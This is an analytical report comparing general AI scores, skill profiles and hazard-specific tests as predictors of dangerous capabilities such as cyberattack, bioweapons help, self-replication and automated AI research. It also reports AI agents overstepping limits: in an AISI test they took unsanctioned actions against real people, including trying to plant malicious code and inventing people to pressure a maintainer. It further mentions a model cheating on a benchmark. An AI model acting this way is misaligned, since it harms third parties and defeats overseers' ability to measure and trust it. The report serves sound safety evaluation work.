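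The eight skills were fairly stable: when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared in nearly the same form. But some skills are only weakly related to the tasks. No task has a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgment, so that skill accounts for at most 14% of the variance on any task. The number of skills also depends on the data and the rule for counting factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors with eigenvalues above 1, as long as the total reached 85% of the variance. Zhu's data contain only one factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

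Maimon and colleagues also compared their skills with an outcome that isn't a benchmark in the usual sense. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer, and the site turns these votes into a rating. Thirteen of the 60 models had ratings. The rank correlations with those ratings were as follows:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with human preference |
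|---|---|
| Average of the eight skills | 0.73 |
| Average of all the tasks | 0.86 |
| One question-answering task (HotpotQA-FullWiki) | 0.97 |

The plain average predicted people's votes better than the skill scores did, and one well-chosen task predicted them better than either. Maimon and colleagues respond that voters reward only some skills, such as confident recall of facts, and neglect others, such as numerical precision. That may be true, but the comparison tested how well each measure predicts which answers people prefer, not whether they should prefer them.

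The comparison also puts the profile at a disadvantage. Averaging the eight skills gives a narrow skill as much weight as general language understanding, and it discards the information that makes a profile different from a single number. A fair test would choose the weights on some models and check them on others, but thirteen models are too few to estimate eight weights, or to establish that 0.86 is really higher than 0.73. The correlation of 0.97 is also questionable because it comes from the best of 44 tasks, picked after the results were known.

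The skills are more clearly useful for saving money on evaluations. Maimon and colleagues ran each of 20 left-out models on only 12 tasks, estimated its eight skills, and used them to predict its scores on the remaining tasks with a mean squared error of 0.095. Predictions made the same way from principal components were substantially worse. To find out what the eight skills add to a general score, one would have to predict the same scores from each model's average on the 12 tasks.

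### Predicting agents' results from cheap questions

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run because a model has to work for many steps in a specially prepared environment. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict results on four of them from ordinary questions. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 questions from a pool of about 60,000, drawn from 19 cheap benchmarks. They chose the questions partly by how closely models' success on a question matched their ranking on the agent benchmark, and partly by how much the question contributed to the overall pattern of scores. They then used a weighted sum of a model's answers to predict its result.

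The study had only 14 models, so the researchers left out each one in turn, repeated the selection and fitting with the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, percentage points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that require web research) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
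| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation. However, small errors can be misleading when the models' scores are close together. On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only about two points, but the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.61, so the predictions can account for at most 37% of the variance.

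The experiment also shows why predictions should be tested on held-out models. Song and colleagues tried lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits their weights together. It matched the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models used for fitting with an error of 0.00 points, but its rank correlation on held-out models was 0.15.

Some of the selected questions seem to support a planning ability. Questions from PlanBench, a test of planning, made up 56 of the 100 selected for SWT-bench and 37 of those for GAIA. But they made up only 7 for SWE-bench Verified, where 63 came from two tests of visual puzzles and web pages, even though the repairs involve only text. Song and colleagues suggest that those visual questions separate the leading models especially well. Chance may also explain the selections. With 60,000 questions and only 13 models, dozens of questions would match a benchmark's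 ranking very closely even if they were unrelated to it. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they were measured on left-out models, but explanations of why a particular question was useful are still open to it.

Song and colleagues compared their method with other ways of selecting questions and with running a random part of the agent benchmark, but they didn't report how well a general score, such as a plain average of the 19 cheap benchmarks, would do. If that average did equally well, the 100 questions would amount to a cheap general score. The results for smaller selections are weak evidence for this, since 25 questions gave an average error of 4.0 points, compared with 3.8 for 100. The difference would probably be larger if the prediction required many separate abilities.

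### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

All these methods infer abilities by finding scores that rise and fall together. ADeLe, a framework from Lexin Zhou and colleagues, instead starts by rating the questions. For each ability, experts write a rubric describing increasing levels of demand, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. This is like recording the height of the bar at each high jump. Knowing which heights an athlete has cleared lets us predict the next jump better than knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of them.

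Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied this method to about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. Their scales run from 0, where a question doesn't need the ability, to 5, a demand that only a small minority of people could meet. They estimate a model's ability c on a matching scale from its record of right and wrong answers. For each ability that a question requires at level D, the model's margin is

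m = c − D.

They then combine the margins so that the weakest counts most:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−m)), and the chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where α is a constant that applies to every model.

Suppose α is 0 and a model has an ability of 5 in factual knowledge and 2 in planning. One task demands knowledge at level 4 and planning at level 1. Both margins are 1, so z is 1 and the chance of success is 73%. A second task demands knowledge at level 1 and planning at level 4, so the margins are 4 and −2. The average of e^(−4) and e^2 is 3.70, so z is −1.31 and the chance of success is 21%. The two tasks have the same total demand, so a general score combined with a single measure of difficulty would predict the same result for both.

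The difference comes entirely from the rule for combining margins. If strength in one ability could fully compensate for weakness in another, z would be the plain average of the margins, which is 1 for both tasks, and both predictions would be 73%. Predicting performance from a profile therefore requires the right rule as well as the right scores. The same difficulty arose with attacks that require several abilities at once.

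Prunty and colleagues chose their rule by simulation. They invented 20 agents with known abilities, generated their answers, and checked how well the method recovered the abilities. Correlations between true and recovered values ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across eight abilities. But they used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers, so the simulation can't show that real models follow that rule. They leave that question to future work.

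They also had trouble separating abilities. They began with 18 and dropped two because the two language models doing the rating disagreed about them. Questions that were demanding in one way were usually demanding in others, so they merged the remaining 16 into eight. The estimates for planning and for reasoning about actions still overlapped considerably with those for other abilities.

The great advantage of such ratings is that people can rate a new task before any model attempts it. To test whether the profile's extra complexity is justified, researchers could leave out whole benchmarks and predict success on each question first from general ability and overall difficulty, then from the separate margins. Comparing the profile with methods that don't use a general score would be less informative, because almost any measure of difficulty should help predict which questions a model gets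 wrong.

### Forecasting time horizons from a general score

If planning horizon were largely independent of general ability, a general score would be a poor predictor of it. Forecasters can check this by relating past models' time horizons to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then predicting a new model's horizon from its ECI score.

Barry forecast an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on an early version. The forecast was 1.8 times the measured horizon, a difference of 0.83 doublings, or about three months of progress if horizons double every four months. With the average slope of 0.6 that METR found, a model with the measured horizon would complete about 71% of 5.5-hour tasks, compared with the 80% that the forecast implied. Some of the error may reflect a real difference between the early version and the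 one Barry made the forecast for.

A close overall fit can still leave errors this large. Suppose the horizons of past models have a standard deviation of three doublings, and ECI explains 90% of the variance (R² = 0.9). The typical error is then 3 × √0.1 = 0.95 doublings, so forecasts are off by a factor of nearly two. R² is high because the models span several years, so it is a poor measure of how well the index separates two models released in the same month.

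A good fit also doesn't mean that planning adds nothing to general ability. Nguyen and Fithian showed that METR's horizon behaves much like a general score for software work, so the two measures should agree. A more informative test would measure how far each model's horizon exceeds what its ECI implies, then check whether that gap improves predictions of a third outcome, such as success at a long research project.

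Current measurements may be too imprecise to show whether a model has an unusually long time horizon for its general ability. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, with cheating counted as failure, ran from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings. If models typically depart from the ECI trend by about one doubling, a single measurement this imprecise can't detect the departure.

### From benchmarks to work

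Nearly all of this evidence is about predicting scores on one test from scores on others. Chatbot Arena is an exception, but it records which answers people prefer, not whether the answers were useful. GDPval resembles professional work more closely, though it is still a benchmark. Zhu cites a comparison by Wan and colleagues, covering only ten models, in which benchmarks designed for particular occupations usually matched or beat generic ones at predicting GDPval scores.

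Prunty and colleagues asked employees what their jobs require. They used answers from 410 people in six fields, including logistics, programming and customer service. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and divided 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each activity. The researchers then scored six AI systems on 18 activities, weighting each system's abilities by the employees' answers.

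Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities, with four older or smaller systems close together behind them. A single score would have given the same top two every time. This is partly because employees gave similar answers for most activities, putting planning, factual knowledge, working memory and language near the top, and partly because the systems' profiles had similar shapes, strong in knowledge and language and weak in reasoning about objects. When one system is at least as good as another at everything, it comes out ahead however the abilities are weighted.

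However, the leading systems had little advantage in knowledge or language. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next-best system 2.37, a large gap on a scale where each additional point multiplies ability by about 2.7. The two Gemini 3 models also led clearly on a combined scale for integrating information and cognitive control (managing mental resources in pursuit of a goal). A general score built mostly from knowledge tests might therefore rank these systems correctly but make them look much closer in ability than they are. This modestly supports measuring planning separately, or at least including enough of it in the general score.

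But these rankings were calculated, and nobody checked them against work the systems had done. The employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it a task demands, so we can't tell from the scores whether a system would succeed. They also described what the work requires of a person, and an AI system might do it differently. Finally, the questions were mainly text, with little long-term planning or tool use, and the systems had no harness. Differences in agentic ability would be hardest to see under those conditions.

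Measured performance also depends on how people judge the work. METR has found that agents do worse when reviewers judge their work as a whole than when automated tests score it. A program can pass every test and still be too poorly documented for a team to use. If every model lost the same share of its successes this way, general scores and profiles would both rank models as well as before. But suppose one model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and produces usable work on 30%, while another passes on 50% and produces usable work on 40%. Any measure that correctly predicts the test results would then rank the two in the wrong order for an employer who needs usable work.

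## Whether profiles predict dangerous capability better than one score

No published study appears to compare a general score, a competence profile and a hazard-specific test as predictors of the same harm. Test results, one randomised trial and a few real incidents provide evidence on four hazards: cyberattack, biological weapons, self-replication and automated AI research. For each hazard, we can ask what the three measures would have led people to expect.

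### A dangerous model with an ordinary general score

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched Project Glasswing, an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Companies such as Microsoft and Google got early access to fix their own products.

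If general ability largely determined hacking ability, Mythos Preview should have stood out on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it apparently didn't. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by Ramez Naam and wrote that the model was "not actually far off trend", which he gave as one reason to stay calm. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside estimate of about 161, made before Epoch AI had published a score. This is almost exactly on trend, since the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, which gives 161 for April 2026 when counting from OpenAI's o1 (142.7 in December 2024) and 159 when counting from GPT-5 (150 in August 2025).

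Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index, probably from a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd reports that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on that version. His best guess was that Anthropic's tests include more coding and agentic work, while Epoch's index depends more on advanced mathematics. A reader objected that both claims rest on the same data, because Naam's graph only converts Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale.

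If the reader is right, both claims can be true. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Naam compared it with the best models from every company. Suppose Anthropic was four months behind the leaders and caught up with them two months later. It would have made six months of progress in two, and the leading score would still be exactly on trend. Todd also thinks Anthropic may simply have caught up after being behind on the ECI.

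Later results suggest that more than catching up was involved. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside, estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a one-time jump at Mythos could explain the public models' scores, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Even so, someone who knew only that general ability was rising faster would have had no particular reason to worry about hacking.

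### What the cyber tests added

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. It gives models short, self-contained tasks, such as breaking into a web application, and uses METR's method to estimate each model's 80% time horizon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

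Nobody can tell by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Both models worked under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

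Epoch AI used a wider set of tests, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber ECI with a variant of the method behind its other domain scores. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). At 14 points a year, 7 months is about 8 points, which would raise an expected score from 50% to about 85% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI.

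These results don't independently confirm AISI's, because the Cyber ECI includes AISI's tests. AISI's simulated attacks were one of the four sources that contributed most to the jump. Like Epoch AI's other domain scores, the Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump but not whether hacking ability grows faster than general ability in the long run.

A hazard-specific test can fail in the same way as any other benchmark, by running out of difficult tasks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some observers concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, since many of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the April version of Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. The other reason it gives is that some of the published results came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. The April version's lead became visible only when researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitGym, which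 contains 898 real vulnerabilities.

METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on software tasks for the early version of Mythos Preview. Todd gives one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. If the horizon doubles every four months, it should have reached about 1.4 hours, so Mythos Preview was four to five months ahead of that trend. This is within Epoch's interval of 3 to 13 months for the Cyber ECI. The software horizon may therefore have been nearly as strong a signal as the cyber tests, although a difference between two noisy measurements is weak evidence.

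Opus 4.6's adaptability score did not predict its ability to attack computer networks. The model scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, yet it could already carry out half the steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The low score therefore did not mean that models couldn't cope with unfamiliar computer systems, at least when nobody was defending them. No transfer score had been published.

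### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Even a single hazard, such as a cyberattack, can require more than one ability. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, such as a line of code that lets an input overflow its allotted memory. The attacker then has to develop an exploit, an input that uses the overflow to take control of the machine. A model could be excellent at one task and mediocre at the other.

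Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development but finds the evidence on vulnerability discovery much less clear. By contrast, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, describes the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as the model's most significant advance. Benchmarks can't settle the disagreement, because leading models have already saturated every discovery benchmark Epoch AI knows of.

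The alternative is to count the vulnerabilities that companies disclose. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, published around 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly high before Mythos Preview. Organisations amend their records after publication, so Epoch AI later revised the June figure to about 1,550 and the earlier high from 440 to 490, which reduced the ratio to about 3.2. July's count of around 2,500 was five times the earlier high.

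The count has several weaknesses as a measure of what AI can do. Project Glasswing paid for much of the searching, with up to $100 million in model usage credits. Companies would also find five times as many flaws if they searched five times as much with their existing tools and each hour stayed as productive. The dates show when flaws were published, not when they were found. The count also omits flaws that companies have found but not yet disclosed, and Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing alone has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities.

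A broader count also shows that the rise began before the announcement. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), all reporting organisations together published 2,035 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in January 2026, 2,926 in March, 4,125 in June and 8,491 in October. Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview before April, which may explain part of the March figure. Changes in reporting practice also affect these totals. For example, the Linux project started assigning its own entries in 2024 and added thousands for old bug fixes.

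Evidence from a single project casts more doubt on how much Mythos Preview improves on earlier tools. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at discovering vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. The result could also mean that curl's code had few flaws left for any tool to find.

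The number of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't measure harm either. Defenders found most of these flaws in order to fix them, so a higher count may mean attackers have fewer to use.

### A twenty-hour attack

AISI's attack simulations test whether a planning horizon measured on software predicts a dangerous capability. In one of them, "The Last Ones", an agent starts inside a company network and has to take it over through a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, 16 steps, and didn't finish the attack in any of its ten attempts.

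METR's measurements would have suggested a better result for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon on software tasks is about 12 hours. Suppose its 80% horizon is one-fifth of that, or 2.4 hours, which is a typical ratio. On METR's curve, the slope is then

β = ln 4 / log₂ 5 = 1.386 / 2.322 = 0.597.

A 20-hour task is log₂(20/12) = 0.737 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.597 × 0.737)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.44) = 0.39.

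With a 39% chance of success on each attempt, ten failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The calculation is only illustrative, because it applies a curve for software tasks to one attack. The result also depends on which horizon goes into it:

| Horizons assumed for Opus 4.6 | Chance on a 20-hour task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software: 12 hours at 50%, 2.4 hours at 80% | 39% | 0.7% |
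| Software: 14 hours at 50%, 1 hour at 80% (Todd) | 45% | 0.2% |
| Cyber: 3 hours at 50%, slope of 0.597 | 16% | 17% |

The cyber horizon in the last row comes from Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours. Ten failures are unsurprising at that horizon. So a test of short hacking tasks forecasts the long attack better than a test of long software tasks does, which favours a hazard-specific test over a general measure of planning horizon.

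But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task, while AISI allowed 100 million on the simulated network, and models were still improving when they reached that limit. If Lyptus had used a larger budget, the cyber horizon would probably have been longer and the forecast less accurate. AISI's 20-hour figure is also an estimate. Opus 4.6 may have been good at most of the attack but unable to do one step. In that case, all ten attempts would have failed for the same reason and would be little more informative than one.

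The software curve fits Mythos Preview better. If the model's 50% horizon is 16 hours (METR's minimum) and its 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, the implied chance of success on a 20-hour task is 45%. The first version AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. Both results are compatible with 45%, but most other results would be too, because ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes in ten, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

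The later version also finished AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed at it, although both went by the same name and presumably had similar general scores. AISI points out that changes of this size don't always coincide with a new release, so a general score or profile measured once for each named model could miss them.

The simulations are easier than real attacks in some ways, since they have no active defenders and don't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. They still gave a useful warning. In July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that cyber tests had already shown such an attack was possible. By then, AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over its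 simulated network. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight and conceded that nobody could easily have predicted the details. But nobody could have made the argument from the models' ECI scores alone, because no published formula converts an ECI score into an ability to break into a company.

### Expert answers and novice hands

In biology, hazard-specific tests gave a wrong, or at least exaggerated, indication of how much AI models would help novices in the laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult practical questions about problems in virus laboratories. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. A reader of these results might reasonably have expected a novice with such a model to do much better in a laboratory than one without it.

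A randomised trial with models from mid-2025 tested this expectation on 153 novices, who attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

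The trial's other main result comes from a statistical model that pooled the separate tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This differs in direction from the result for the whole sequence, but the two are compatible because so few people finished the sequence that one more success in the AI group would have made the groups equal. The separate tasks provide more data, but their interval still includes both a moderate reduction in success and a large increase.

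The trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

A general score would not have been a better guide. With an ECI of 147, o3 was among the leading models of its time, but that score doesn't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive in a dish. Planning horizon was probably of little use too, because people did the physical work and decided what to do next. The abilities that mattered may have included diagnosing a mistake from a beginner's poor description of it, which few benchmarks measure. The beginner's own ability to ask good questions and follow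 the answers also mattered.

Hazard-specific tests can resemble a hazard without measuring the abilities it requires. For example, answering a question about a failed virology experiment doesn't take the manual skill needed to do the experiment. The network simulations are less limited in this way, because attacking a simulated computer takes much the same commands as attacking a real one. The trial itself was a much closer sample of the hazard, but its results apply only to models that are now more than a year old, and there is no comparable result for the models of 2026.

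### Passing the parts and passing the whole

Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without permission. AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test parts of this process separately, including obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that success on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI still judged that models of that time were unlikely to self-replicate in the real world.

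Both findings can be right, because an average over the parts says almost nothing by itself about the whole. Suppose replication takes four stages and a model averages 60% across them:

| How the successes are distributed | Chance of completing all four stages |
|---|---|
| 80% on three stages, never on the fourth | 0% |
| 60% on every stage, independently | 13% |
| 60% on every stage, always succeeding or failing together | 60% |
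| 60% on every stage, independently, with three tries at each | 77% |

The last row differs from the second only in what happens after a failure. A 60% success rate at renting a server is high enough to be dangerous if failure has no consequences and the model can try again, but the model gets only one try if a failed attempt alerts the developer. Component tests seldom include this difference, and AISI's simulated network doesn't include it because alarms there have no consequences.

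The network results allow a rough check of whether average progress predicts finishing. If an agent has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and stops at its first failure, averaging 16 steps requires a 95.3% success rate per step, which gives it a 22% chance of finishing. Averaging 22 steps requires 97.6% per step and gives a 46% chance. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, finished none of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three. Both finished less often than the formula predicts, though with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the later steps were harder than the earlier ones, and partial progress made the models look closer to success than they were.

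Failing some component tests doesn't prove a system is safe either. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a system might learn a missing skill during the task, from instructions or from its own mistakes. A system that narrowly fails every component test could then complete the full task with a little help. They also doubt that the warning signs testers look for must appear before the dangerous ability does. A single improvement, such as a better harness, could bring the components and the complete capability to a dangerous level at the same time.

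The theoretical case for a competence profile is strongest for self-replication. Component tests show which steps a model can do. A measure of execution length would show how many it can do in a row, and a measure of adaptability would show how well it recovers when a step goes wrong. Combining these results could narrow the 0% to 77% range, but nobody has published a test of complete self-replication that would show whether such a calculation works. AISI's component results are also too old to describe current models.

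### Automated AI research

Developers worry that automated AI research could speed up progress faster than safety work can keep up. The obvious test for this hazard is to have AI agents do research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering and each question led to a finished paper, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

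Two papers are a small sample, but the split between engineering and research is informative. A general score built from coding and mathematics would have predicted this split poorly, and so would METR's time horizon, because both depend mostly on tasks with a clear right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had spoiled its time-horizon measurement, and METR relied partly on general benchmark scores to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in research. In that case, the general scores were more useful than the time horizon, though still imperfect.

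A test of autonomous research can also miss the hazard, because AI can speed up research while people remain in charge. This seems to have happened at Anthropic, where METR found that human researchers still controlled the work and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant, according to The Indian Express. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could still increase.

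This is consistent with the rejected papers because Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could replace researchers, while METR examined whether agents made researchers faster. The models also differed, since Anthropic's staff had unreleased ones that Kirgis and colleagues couldn't have tested.

METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was low, and found that it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR also found that a staff survey, one of the main pieces of evidence, showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

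Todd illustrates how large the errors in such surveys could be. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at around 1.6. Todd estimates that this would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, the exponent is about 0.39 (ln 1.2 / ln 1.6), and fourfold productivity would make progress 1.7 times as fast. By November, staff using the company's best internal model reported being 12 times as productive, which on the same assumption would make progress 2.6 times as fast. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9.

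For that estimate, METR used the growth of Anthropic's index, a general score, to measure how fast research was progressing, so the index was closer to the outcome than to a predictor of it. It can show that research has accelerated, but a sudden rise in the next model's score would come at the same time as the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

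Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. For this hazard, the best measurements may be internal records of who did which piece of work, and those are the least likely to become public.

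### A comparison that researchers could already run

Hazard-specific tests have worked best for cyberattack, where they flagged two models as exceptional, while the ECI, a general score, apparently rated one of them as ordinary. Results for other hazards suggest that this success depends on how closely a test resembles the harmful activity. Virology questions don't test laboratory work, component tests of self-replication don't test whether a model can combine the steps, and tests of autonomous research don't cover the help AI gives human researchers.

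A direct comparison would also be easiest for cyberattack. AISI has published results for ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". Researchers could try to predict the average number of steps each model completes from its ECI, then add its software time horizon, and then its success rate on AISI's short hacking tasks. The short tasks would be the hazard-specific predictor, so the predictor and the outcome would come from different tests. The researchers would report how much each addition improves held-out accuracy.

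Ten models are too few for a firm answer. They span about two years, so the researchers would also have to subtract the trend over time, leaving even less variation to explain. They could get more data from the same models by running each one with several token budgets and harnesses, although repeated runs of one model are not independent. Adding active defenders, as AISI plans to do, would make the comparison more favourable to adaptability, which the present simulation hardly requires. In biology, the same design would be far more expensive, because each model would need its own laboratory trial with enough novices to detect a difference.

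## From dangerous capability to risk: propensity, access and safeguards

Even a perfect forecast of which models can take over a company's network wouldn't tell us how many networks they will take over. The model or its user also has to attempt the attack, the model needs access to the target, and the safeguards have to fail. The damage could then be large or small. For one route to harm, the expected damage over a year is

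jobs × P(attempt) × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × P(success) × cost per success,

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. The formula covers only a single route, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that blocking one step of a route may leave other routes open.

### A stronger model with a lower risk

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for a million programming jobs a year, and the danger is that the model it picks will attack an outside system without authorization.

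| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in which it attempts an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that it has network access | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards miss the attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 80% | 30% |
| **Expected break-ins a year** | **0.8** | **6** |

The weaker model causes 7.5 times as many break-ins because it attempts 20 times as many attacks, which more than offsets its lower success rate.

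But this ranking reverses if each break-in by the stronger model does ten times as much damage as one by the weaker model, because the stronger model's expected damage is then a third higher. It also reverses under misuse. If criminals order the attacks and neither model refuses, both make the same number of attempts, and the stronger one succeeds 2.7 times as often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra likewise distinguishes harm through misuse from harm through misalignment, where the model itself oversteps.

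The probabilities also affect one another. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system, unlike most engineered systems, can find ways to fail that nobody foresaw. A more capable model may therefore get past more of its safeguards. But in the example, even safeguards that missed 80% of the stronger model's attempts would let through only 3.2 break-ins a year.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

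In late July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its researchers had run a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

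A cyber score would hardly have separated these two models, because AISI had already found that both could consistently take over its simulated company network. Yet Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another company's agent had left in public. The 19 actions split 17 to 2 between the models, but most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so that count exaggerates how much we know about the difference between the models.

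The test conditions probably contributed too. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt listed several off-limits systems but included no rules on how the agents could use the internet. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

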